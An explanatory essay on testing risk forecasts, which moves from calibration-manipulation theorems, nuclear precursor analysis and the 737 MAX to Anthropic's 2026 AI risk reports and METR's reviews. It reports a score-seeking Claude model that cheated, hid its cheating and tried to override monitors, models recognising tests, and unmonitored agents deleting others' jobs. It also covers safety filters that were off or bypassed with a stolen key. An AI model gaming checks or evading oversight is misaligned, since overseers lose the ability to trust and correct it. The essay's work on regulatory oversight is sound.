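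Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts are badly calibrated. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing partly at random, and very little randomness is enough. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a method that chooses between two almost identical forecasts, so the opponent is unsure only of the last digit.

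Hart's proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any random choices in it. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Over many days, it would rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and similarly for the other figures.
2. Limit the game to a fixed number of days and a fixed list of possible forecasts, so that each player has a finite number of strategies.
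3. Apply the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a finite game where players may randomise, if a player has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might use, then the player also has one strategy that does equally well against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the weather.

Hart also shows that N³ daily forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. This means 1,000 forecasts guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points, and a million guarantee at most one point. Few developers will ever file 1,000 comparable forecasts with a regulator, so the theorem doesn't give them a practical way to deceive regulators.

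A developer can pass weaker tests much more quickly. Suppose a regulator checks only whether the developer's average forecast matches the share of months with a serious incident. The developer can start at 50%, then forecast 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of months with an incident, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half an incident, so after 100 months the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share, even though the individual forecasts are useless.

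Two forecasters can also be equally well calibrated but differ greatly in skill. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A regulator that checked only calibration would miss this difference, which shows up in a proper score such as the Brier score.

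### What other tests can be passed in ignorance

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, proved that a very large class of tests cannot catch an ignorant forecaster. In their model, an expert submits a theory, which gives the probability of the next event after every possible history. The expert may know the true probabilities or nothing at all, and the tester cannot tell which. The tester announces in advance which histories would lead them to reject each theory.

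The theorem applies to any "future-independent" test that rarely rejects a true theory, say no more than 5% of the time. A test is future-independent if its verdict depends only on what has happened and on the forecasts the expert made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant expert can choose a theory at random in a way that passes such a test with a probability as close to 95% as the expert likes, whatever happens. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. The result covers calibration tests and likelihood-ratio tests against a fixed alternative, and unlimited data does not help the tester.

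These theorems are about abstract experts and testers, so applying them to AI regulation is a matter of inference. Three of the assumptions need checking:

- **The tester must be willing to accept any theory.** A regulator usually knows something already and can reject an absurd theory at once. But it isn't enough for everyone to agree that the probability lies within some range, such as 0 to 10%, because the theorem still holds for theories within that range.
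- **The expert knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose each test.** Developers usually know the rules, since regulators publish them. No random choice of theory can pass every possible test at once, so a regulator gains something by keeping the method of grading secret until the forecasts are in.
- **The tester looks only at forecasts and data.** A regulator can also ask for the developer's reasons and inspect its evidence, and the theorem doesn't apply to that kind of scrutiny.

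Time limits make the tester's position worse. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) drops the requirement of future-independence and proves that, unless the tester restricts the permitted theories in certain ways, an ignorant expert can avoid rejection for any fixed number of periods with high probability. The expert chooses the number in advance, so if a regulator must decide within ten years, an ignorant developer only needs a strategy that lasts ten years. Such a strategy would be very complicated, and no developer is known to have tried one. But because it is possible, passing a test of this kind is weak evidence of knowledge.

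### Contracts for theories that could be proved wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could conclusively refute it. Regulators might likewise ask developers for claims that could turn out to be definitely false, and punish those that do. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, whose journal version came out in 2011, examined whether payments and penalties of this kind would separate informed experts from ignorant ones. They define three kinds of contract:

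- Under a **falsification contract**, the tester pays the expert a sum u for a falsifiable theory, which here means one that always rules out some future sequence of events, whatever has happened so far. If a sequence that the theory ruled out then occurs, the expert pays a penalty d.
- Under a **verification contract**, the expert may pay a fee when submitting the theory. Once data arrive, money can only go to the expert, as a reward for results that fit.
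- Under a **refutation contract**, the expert may receive a fee at the start. Once data arrive, money can only go from the expert to the tester, as a penalty for results that do not fit. A falsification contract is a special case.

A contract works if informed experts accept it whatever the true probabilities are, and ignorant experts refuse it. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that ignorant experts judge a contract by its worst case, which should make them easy to deter.

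An urn example shows why a falsification contract fails to screen out ignorant experts. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours. The tester pays an expert $100 to name a colour that will not come up in a single draw, and the expert pays a $1,000 penalty if it does. An expert who has seen inside names the rarest colour. Its chance of being drawn is at most 10%, so the expected penalty is at most $100 and the expert accepts. An ignorant expert can pick a colour at random. Whatever the urn contains, that colour has a 10% chance of coming up, so the ignorant expert breaks even and has no reason to refuse. If the tester pays less, the ignorant expert will refuse, but so will an informed expert who has seen equal numbers of every colour.

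More data makes the contract easier to exploit. The expert can pick a long sequence of results at random and declare it impossible, then do the same with longer and longer sequences for later periods. If each result is yes or no, a randomly picked sequence of 20 has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the actual results. The expert's theory is falsifiable in Popper's sense but will almost certainly never be falsified, so even a large penalty would do little to deter the expert. A developer could do something similar by ruling out a few very specific accidents, so a regulator that wants falsifiable claims should choose what the claims are about.

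Verification contracts also fail. Under mild conditions on the payments, an ignorant expert will accept any verification contract that an informed one would, and no expert would spend even a small sum to become informed. A regulator that only gave bonuses for forecasts that fitted the data would therefore have trouble attracting informed experts or encouraging developers to become informed.

Some refutation contracts do deter ignorant experts without deterring informed ones. Olszewski and Sandroni build one from Popper's example of the white swans, in which people observe one swan at a time. The tester uses the expert's theory to calculate a number m large enough that, if the theory is right, the chance of seeing at least m white swans in a row and then one of another colour is at most 5%. The expert receives $10 at the start and pays $100 if that happens, so an informed expert expects to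 gain at least $5. An ignorant expert can pick a theory at random, but some run of white swans will always be long enough to have at least a 90% chance of exceeding the m for that theory. If a black swan followed that run, the ignorant expert would expect to lose at least $80, so one who fears the worst case refuses the contract.

This contract would be useless for catastrophic risk, although it looks well suited to a long quiet record that ends in disaster. If a developer claims a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, m is about 30,000 years. The developer would owe the penalty only if the first catastrophe came after that, so it would pay nothing if one happened next year. The contract deters ignorant experts only under the assumption that they worry about events that far away.

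### Ways to tell knowledge from ignorance

The theorem about future-independent tests doesn't apply to the swan contract, because the tester needs the expert's whole theory to calculate m. Other tests that ignorant experts cannot be sure of passing also use predictions conditional on data nobody has seen yet, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". By this reasoning, a regulator learns more from a developer that files conditional estimates in advance than from one that files a new forecast every six months. But an ignorant developer can still pass if, at each point, it forecasts only a fixed period ahead, such as the next two years. The tests that are known to work require a prediction for every possible history, which no developer could supply.

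*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a less demanding test. The expert names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about future frequencies, and the tester then checks that prediction. An informed expert passes, and an ignorant one cannot manipulate the test. The test requires that the process follow a pattern people can learn from data. Ordinary misuse may follow such a pattern, but it is hard to argue that a first catastrophe would.

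Regulators can also test rival experts against each other. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their records can identify that expert, to any desired precision, within a fixed time. The tester needs no prior knowledge and no conditional predictions. An ignorant expert who can hedge against any possible data still cannot hedge against a rival who knows the probabilities.

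Suppose an informed critic correctly gives some incidents a 90% chance and others 10%, while an ignorant developer says 50% every time. If the two types of incident are equally common, the developer is perfectly calibrated. Even so, the likelihood ratio shifts towards the critic on average with each result, and reaches 20 to 1 after about eight forecasts. But like an event-free record, this comparison can do little to separate two tiny estimates of catastrophic risk.

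Quite possibly, neither a developer nor its critic knows the true probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. For instance, the regulator would look at how often the incident happened when the developer said 10% and the critic said 30%. They show that a similar test can stop several ignorant experts from all passing, but it also fails some experts who know the true probabilities.

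A regulator's own knowledge helps too. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009) gives the tester a prior opinion about how the data might arise, and finds that a likelihood test will then probably separate informed experts from ignorant ones. The test compares the expert's forecasts with the tester's own predictions, so it can reject an informed expert when the tester quickly learns the true probabilities unaided. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic 2026) finds that judges with better private information are more likely to identify the real expert among competing sources. If that holds for AI, a regulator with its own technical staff would gain more from a dispute between a developer and its critics than the general public would.

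*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) makes the falsification contract work by changing one assumption. In Olszewski and Sandroni's model, the informed expert already knows the probabilities and can learn nothing more. Whitmeyer and Zhang let the informed expert pay for further investigation, which the ignorant expert cannot do.

In their example, there are two possible outcomes. The expert is paid 250 to name the one that will not happen, and loses 600 if it does happen. An ignorant expert can only guess, with an even chance of being wrong, so their expected result is 250 − 300 = −50 and they refuse. An informed expert who thinks the outcomes equally likely can pay 50 for a test that is right 75% of the time. Their expected result is then 250 − 150 − 50 = 50, so they accept. An expert who starts out at least two-thirds sure of the answer can skip the test and still expect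 50 or more.

The size of the penalty determines whether the expert investigates. The test reduces the chance of error from 50% to 25%, so an expert who starts at even odds gains from paying for the test only if the penalty is above 200. An AI regulator could apply the same reasoning to a developer's claim that its next model will not pass a particular dangerous-capability test. The penalty for being wrong would have to be large compared with the cost of checking, or the developer would do better to guess.

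Whitmeyer and Zhang's result is limited when an ignorant expert has a definite opinion that the tester does not know. No contract then keeps out every such expert while keeping every informed one, although some come close. The result also requires that everyone see the outcome and that the tester be able to collect the penalty. A regulator could meet both requirements for a claim about a capability test next spring, but not for a claim about a catastrophe.

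## Near misses and broken assumptions as early evidence

A catastrophe usually requires several failures to happen together, and some of those failures happen on their own much more often. An event in which only some of them happen is called a precursor. If a model breaks out of its test environment and staff stop it before it does damage, the developer learns something about how often its models break out and how well its staff catch them.

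Counting precursors can test a risk estimate much sooner than waiting for the harm. Suppose a developer puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 1,000, but they agree that 1 breakout in 1,000 would end in catastrophe. The developer should therefore expect a breakout about once in ten years, and the critic about once a year. The chance of a year without a breakout is 90% if the developer is right and 37% if the critic is right. A little over three years without a breakout would favour the developer by 20 to 1. Equally strong evidence from the absence of catastrophes would take about 3,300 years to collect.

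This works only if both sides agree on the chance that a breakout leads to catastrophe. If they don't, the critic can reasonably take each near miss as a sign that the models are dangerous, and the developer can just as reasonably take it as a sign that the safeguards work. If staff caught all 30 of 30 breakouts, the rule of three would support a claim that they miss at most 10%, which is far weaker than a claim that they miss at most 1 in 1,000. Somebody therefore has to estimate the chances of the remaining steps between a breakout and catastrophe.

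### How the US nuclear regulator measures a near miss

In 1978 a committee reviewing the main US study of reactor risk recommended that analysts examine precursors as they appeared. The next year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, set up a programme to study precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

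Nuclear plants have to report certain events to the NRC. Contractors fully review 100 to 200 of these reports a year and screen out about 85% of all reports. For the rest, an analyst changes a computer model of the plant to reflect what went wrong. The model contains the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core, and the analyst uses it to recalculate the probability of core damage. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the chance that core damage would follow. If equipment was out of order but wasn't needed during that time, the result is how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

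Suppose a plant that loses outside power needs at least one of two diesel generators, and each independently fails to start 1 time in 100, so both fail 1 time in 10,000. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the chance of losing both was 1 in 100, even if the other did start. The programme also looks for separate faults that overlapped in time, because two minor faults can be serious together.

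The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the number of events above each level from 1969 to 2005, out of 63,005 that the programme evaluated.

| Category | Chance of core damage, or increase in it | Events, 1969–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1 million | 262 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 | 26 |

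The threshold is higher for some disruptions, so that routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment works do not count as precursors. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. During scheduled inspections, workers found severe damage to the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, boric acid had eaten through 6¾ inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel liner 3/16 of an inch thick still contained the high-pressure coolant, and it had bulged.

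The NRC calculated that the plant's condition had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. This figure combined several faults. If the liner had burst, pumps would have had to replace the escaping coolant and then recirculate water from a sump, but debris might have clogged the sump, and the pumps might have failed while recirculating. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 10% chance of a burst and a 6% chance that cooling then fails give a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. If the sump and pumps in this example had been sound, and cooling failed after only 1 in 1,000 bursts, the same hole would have given a 1 in 10,000 chance.

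The calculation came too late to affect any decision about running the plant. NIRS reports that the NRC had shelved an order that was based on its own staff's safety concerns and let the plant run until February. In 2004 the NRC was still sending out a preliminary analysis for review.

### Comparing the total with plants' own risk models

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme's main aim is to measure the combined risk from all US plants over a period, rather than the risk from each plant. To do this, analysts can add up the probabilities that each event would have led to core damage. Ten events that each had a 1 in 10 chance imply one expected accident, even if no core damage occurred. Dividing the total by the years of reactor operation gives a rate, which analysts can compare with the average rate from the plants'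 own risk models. If the models are right, the two rates should roughly agree.

The events from 1969 to 2005 add up to at least 0.36 expected accidents, counting each event at the lowest value in its band. US reactors ran for roughly 3,000 reactor-years in that time, so the rate is at least about 1 in 8,000 per reactor-year. If the plants' own models had given an average of 1 in 20,000, they would have implied a total of only 0.15, and the regulator would have had reason to ask what the models left out.

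However, three events, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, account for 0.30 of the 0.36. Without them, the minimum falls to 0.06. If plants fixed the weaknesses those events exposed, the historical total also overstates today's risk.

The sum also double-counts any route to an accident that passes through two separately counted precursors, and it omits routes with no visible precursor. The NRC calculates the sum with its own plant models, but the comparison will not reveal a danger that both those models and the plants' models omit. AI developers have no agreed model of this kind, so they would have to argue about nearly every number.

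### The 737 MAX analysis

A regulator can also calculate the danger in time and still not act on it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Eight days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond.

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed a risk analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX, described in the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft. The analysis predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes, with over 2,900 deaths, during the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix the MCAS flight-control software. It assumed 4,800 aircraft, a life of about 30 years and pilots who had received the FAA's directive. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 a second one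 crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

The FAA was deciding about the next seven months, when the estimated risk was much smaller than the lifetime figure. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is about 1 per 10,000 aircraft a year. The fleet had grown to 387 by March 2019, so that rate implied only about a 2% chance of another crash before July, and about a 1% chance of one by the date of the Ethiopian crash. Officials who accepted the analysis could have thought the short-term risk tolerable, although few passengers would have agreed.

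The larger problem was the FAA's assumption that only 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If 1 in 10 responded wrongly, the predicted number of crashes would be ten times higher, and the chance of a crash before July would be about 20%. Boeing had evidence against this assumption. One of its test pilots had taken about ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

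The FAA had no published rule for how much predicted risk would ground a fleet. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) quotes the agency's reply that it had used the analysis to validate its earlier directive. The committee could not establish which senior leaders knew of the analysis, and the FAA's head of aviation safety told committee staff that he wasn't familiar with the details. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

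The action that an indicator triggers needs to be set before anyone knows the reading. Banks' trading models work this way. If a bank has too many days of unexpected loss, its capital requirement rises by an amount set in advance. If the FAA had set a limit on short-term risk, its officials would have had to ground the aircraft or explain why not, and to defend the 1 in 100. The Transportation Department's inspector general later told the FAA to document how it makes such decisions, as HSToday reported. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* adds that the FAA's guidance on these analyses was a decade old and lacked numerical data on how people behave. The FAA agreed to all seven recommendations.

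### Testing the assumptions

Boeing's simulator result was a defeater, a finding that undermines a stated step in a safety argument. Before anyone else died, it showed that the argument for flying was weak. A developer can list possible defeaters when it writes its safety case, then look for them.

Engineers track some of the claims in a safety case with safety performance indicators. Each indicator measures whether one claim is still true, with a limit beyond which the claim has failed. Suppose the safety case for a self-driving car assumes that the car detects 99.9% of pedestrians from at least 50 metres away. If it detects only 99%, the assumption is false even if the car has never hit anyone. Engineers can discover this in days, because the car passes pedestrians constantly.

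Much of Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment depends on the assumption that its models are unlikely to act dangerously without leaving evidence. One reliable indicator of whether that assumption holds would therefore be more useful than several indicators for the claims that depend on it.

One assumption behind Anthropic's safety monitoring has already proved wrong. The company monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. Training should not reward or penalise that reasoning, because a model could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all such grading from training. But its estimates, quoted by thezvi, are that training mistakenly exposed the reasoning to grading in 0.2% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks the error made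 Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less truthful.

### The filters that were not running

Anthropic's rating for known biological weapons relied heavily on its blocking classifiers, filters that monitor conversations and stop a model from giving dangerous help. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic listed which of the rating's assumptions it was monitoring, so readers can compare some of them with what it disclosed in August.

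| Assumption in February | How Anthropic checked it | What it later found |
|---|---|---|
| The filters work in the same way wherever people use the models | Identical test prompts on Amazon's, Google's and its own platforms | They did not run on contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Only vetted people can use the models without filters | Manual vetting and searches for leaked credentials | About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by outside vendors, had such access |
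| Filter outages that let harmful answers through are rare | Periodic inventories of models and safeguards | The gap lasted eleven months |

The exemptions listed in February covered up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and US government users with security clearances. Excluding the government users, the number of people who accidentally had unfiltered access was nearly five times the most that the exemptions allowed.

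According to The Next Web, the cause was a flag meant for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the dangerous conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. The consistency checks missed the problem because they covered three platforms and the contractors used another. An indicator can only test the places somebody has thought to include, so a developer also needs a way to check the list for gaps. For example, it could compare its inventory of filtered routes with its total computing use and investigate any traffic the inventory doesn't explain.

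After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search the affected conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

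The search was weakest in the exercise conversations, where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a role in these exercises would have been enough. A sample of 30 exercise conversations showed no problem, but up to about one in ten of the 378 could still have had one. Anthropic could easily have read them all.

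An analyst could treat the gap as the NRC treats a broken generator. To estimate the added risk, the analyst would multiply the chance that a would-be attacker was among the contractors by the chance that this person obtained enough help and the chance that the help led to a mass-casualty attack. With invented figures of 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, the result would be 1 in 100,000. Anthropic published no figures of its own. Its review mainly supports a lower figure for the second chance, because the company expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. But it has said that it is not confident about this, since one long session might be enough to produce a usable plan.

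Anthropic corrected February's rating from "very low but not negligible" to "low", although it had found no attacker. It also said that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it did not know about. This second conclusion matters more for the rating, because fixing one filter does not turn on any other safeguard that is off. The August report contained further examples. In one, quoted by thezvi, the company discovered that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misaligned behaviour out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. In another, an employee whose AI use was not monitored had a model start new agents with access to very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring those agents either, and they were discovered only because one of them deleted other people's jobs.

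In all these cases, staff believed that a safeguard was working when it was not. A safety case that gives each safeguard a separate, small chance of failure would underestimate this shared weakness. A better indicator would be how long safeguards stay off before someone notices. The contractor filters were off for eleven months before anyone noticed. When contractors used a stolen access key to reach Mythos Preview without filters, the route was open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it and contained it within 90 minutes.

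### What could serve as indicators for AI now

Incident counts are the most obvious candidate for early evidence, but they depend on who is counting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its monitor from news articles. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of the August risk report itself. Such entries could become more common because there is more harm, because journalists are reporting more, or because companies are more candid.

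Developers can count attacks on their own services more directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These cases show what attackers try to do, but they include only operations that the company noticed. A company with better detection will therefore report more cases from the same amount of misuse.

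The success rate of attacks is more useful, because it tests a step in the safety argument. Anthropic had forecast that "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that defeat its filters across many dangerous questions, would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February, it knew of none that had been public in the previous six months or more. It pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding one, and more than 100 people a month were trying. The jailbreaks that they and other testers found in private took longer to fix than the company had hoped. Repair time is another good indicator, because the longer a jailbreak goes unfixed, the more time an attacker has to complete a long project.

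A cheating rate measures how often an AI agent breaks the rules to finish a set of test tasks. If one model cheated in 1% of runs and another in 60%, the difference would be evidence about their ordinary reliability. But nobody could convert it into a risk of catastrophe without an estimate of how often cheating on a task leads to something worse.

No published evidence shows that any of these measures predicts severe harm from AI, and nobody can check them against AI catastrophes because there have been none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the whole field lacks a stable scientific consensus.

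According to thezvi, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. The model then cheated in situations unlike those in its training. When researchers told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor. On tasks without a score, it behaved well and showed no sign of broader misalignment. Frequent cheating may therefore be a precursor to attempts to evade oversight, which are serious in themselves, but it does not imply that a model has dangerous goals of its own. The experiment involved only one model and was still in progress.

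Regulators could get better evidence without waiting for a catastrophe by recording each model's cheating rate at release and checking whether models with high rates later took more unauthorised actions per million tasks. If the rates did not predict even those incidents, they would be poor evidence about rarer ones.

Capability tests can also give early warning. Anthropic's CoBench asks models to diagnose problems that its staff solved in the past. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so readers can see how far the models are from that level. The company has also named security and monitoring measures that it plans to complete before its models can automate research to that degree. This plan comes closer than a risk label to setting an action in advance, but it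 is weaker than a promise to stop if the work is late.

### How indicators fail

An indicator becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve the number itself. The NRC once set itself a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. An event rated just below 1 in 1,000 would not count against that goal, so a slightly more optimistic assumption about a repair crew could be enough to exclude it. The agency reduces the temptation by keeping the programme separate from the staff who license plants and by having other analysts review each result. An AI developer could lower a model's cheating rate by training it on tasks like those in a public test, without making it more honest elsewhere. Models can also recognise tests, and the score-seeking version of Opus 4.8 cheated less when researchers described a task as a test for cheating.

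Developers that look for incidents and publish them can appear more dangerous than developers that don't. Suppose one company has 10 serious incidents and finds 80% of them, while another has 40 and finds 10%. The first reports eight and the second reports four. Publishing also invites scrutiny. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real computer systems in three of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent a follow-up letter asking whether there were others and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The questions are reasonable, but a rival that had never searched its test runs would not have received them. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards.

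Damages for near misses could make this worse unless companies also had to report them. Nuclear plants can't stay silent as easily, because the law specifies which events they must report and the NRC calculates for itself how serious each one was. Anthropic has proposed that AI developers report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they happen. A rule that covered only actual harm would have missed the contractor filters, so it would also need to cover safeguards that were off. It would work better if the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than any penalty that followed from reporting one.

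Developers can also drop an indicator or move its threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic described offline monitoring, a slower search of past conversations, as a possible way to find jailbreaks in real use and measure how often people discovered them. By February 2026 it had deprioritized this work because the results were not useful enough to act on. This removed one of the few direct measures of successful misuse, though it may have been a sensible use of staff. thezvi accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants much stronger reasons for changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

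The NRC has changed its thresholds too. Since 1988 it has excluded uncomplicated shutdowns, so simple counts of precursors from before and after that year are not comparable. When a definition changes, regulators can require results under both the old and new versions for a time. If Anthropic had reported both when it reworded its threshold for new biological weapons, readers could have seen whether the rating of "low" held under each.

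## Independent review of the argument behind the number

Reviewers can find weak assumptions in a risk estimate before an incident exposes them. For each piece of evidence, they ask how likely it would be if the claim were false. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false does not support it. If the argument has no stronger evidence, a reviewer can reject it without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

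In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument behind Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research. Claude models had saturated most of Anthropic's own tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. The survey therefore provides no evidence for one of those views over the other (a likelihood ratio of 1), and surveying 1,000 people would not change that.

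METR had other objections to the survey. Five of the 16 participants initially gave more worrying answers. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never answered the question directly. Rechecking only the worrying answers can bias the result. If a fifth of all initial answers were wrong, the follow-up would on average correct one wrongly worrying answer among the five and miss about two wrongly reassuring answers among the other 11. METR saw no sign that the messages had strongly pressured anyone, but it had read only summaries of them.

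Staff taking the survey were also told that it was a main input to the threshold decision, and one of its headings referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge such things well in any case. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic asked whether AI could fully replace researchers, but AI could also speed up progress enough to be dangerous if it ran every experiment while people chose the direction. The company also treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other sciences without giving reasons.

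METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. A regulator should still care that the survey was inadequate evidence, because it could have produced the same reassuring result for a more capable model.

### Agreeing with a rating and faulting the argument

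METR can reach a split verdict like this because it grades each claim separately on whether the developer presented enough information, how good the reasoning is, and whether METR agrees. It calls a problem "critical" only if the problem probably affects the main conclusion. A "significant" problem casts real doubt on a step in the argument, but the conclusion still holds.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found no critical problems and agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, three significant and nine minor problems remained. One minor problem was that Anthropic had cited how easily malicious prompts tricked Claude Opus 4 as evidence that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, although a capable model can also be easy to trick.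 One significant problem was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

The reviewers also improved the report's factual claims. They sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked for more detail on some of the answers. Anthropic had described one kind of pressure on the model during training as negligible, but when it looked again, it found evidence that this might be wrong and revised parts of the report. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview when it published.

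In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic's sabotage rating for Opus 4.6, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

A few weeks of use without incident provide almost no evidence about the rate of a rare catastrophe, but they provide better evidence about what a model can do, because users try many things that testers did not. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability its developer missed, and an 80% chance that users would reveal the ability within six weeks if it existed. If six weeks pass and users reveal nothing, the chance that the model has such an ability falls to about 5%. But the developer gets this evidence only after releasing the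 model, so it cannot inform the decision to release. The developer never gets this evidence for a model that only its own staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

### Published standards for hurricane models

METR decides for itself how much evidence is adequate, and another reviewer might set a different standard. Florida has avoided this difficulty in reviewing models that estimate hurricane losses. Insurers there once set rates using a few decades of claims, a period that included few severe storms. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, they turned to computer simulations, and regulators had to judge estimates of losses so large that they might occur once in a century. In 1995, the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models insurers could use to set rates.

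The commission publishes its standards for meteorology, statistics, building damage, actuarial calculations and software in advance. A company that wants approval files documents showing how its model meets each standard. A team of specialists then visits the company and inspects its code and data, including trade secrets that the public does not see. The commission hears from the team and the company before it votes. To be approved, a model must meet every standard. The commission regularly revises the standards, and companies must then resubmit their models.

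Many of the standards test whether a model makes sense, which a reviewer can determine without knowing the true risk. If a builder makes a house stronger and nothing else changes, the predicted loss must not rise. A policy with a larger deductible must not cost the insurer more. The simulated storms must be reasonably consistent with those that have struck since 1900. The company must also show which inputs affect the results most.

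When the commission accepts a model, it establishes only that the model met the standards, not that the model is right. It has accepted competing models that predict different losses for the same houses, so at least some of them must be wrong.

An AI regulator could write similar rules. A developer's estimate should not fall when it removes a safeguard, or when a model becomes more capable and nothing else changes. A survey used to support a rating of "very low" should let people report a probability that low, which is why METR suggested adding an option of less than 1%. Florida's reviewers can also compare simulations with more than a century of storms and large numbers of insurance claims. AI reviewers have no comparable record, so an AI risk model could satisfy every rule about consistency and still be far too optimistic.

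### When only insiders understand the science

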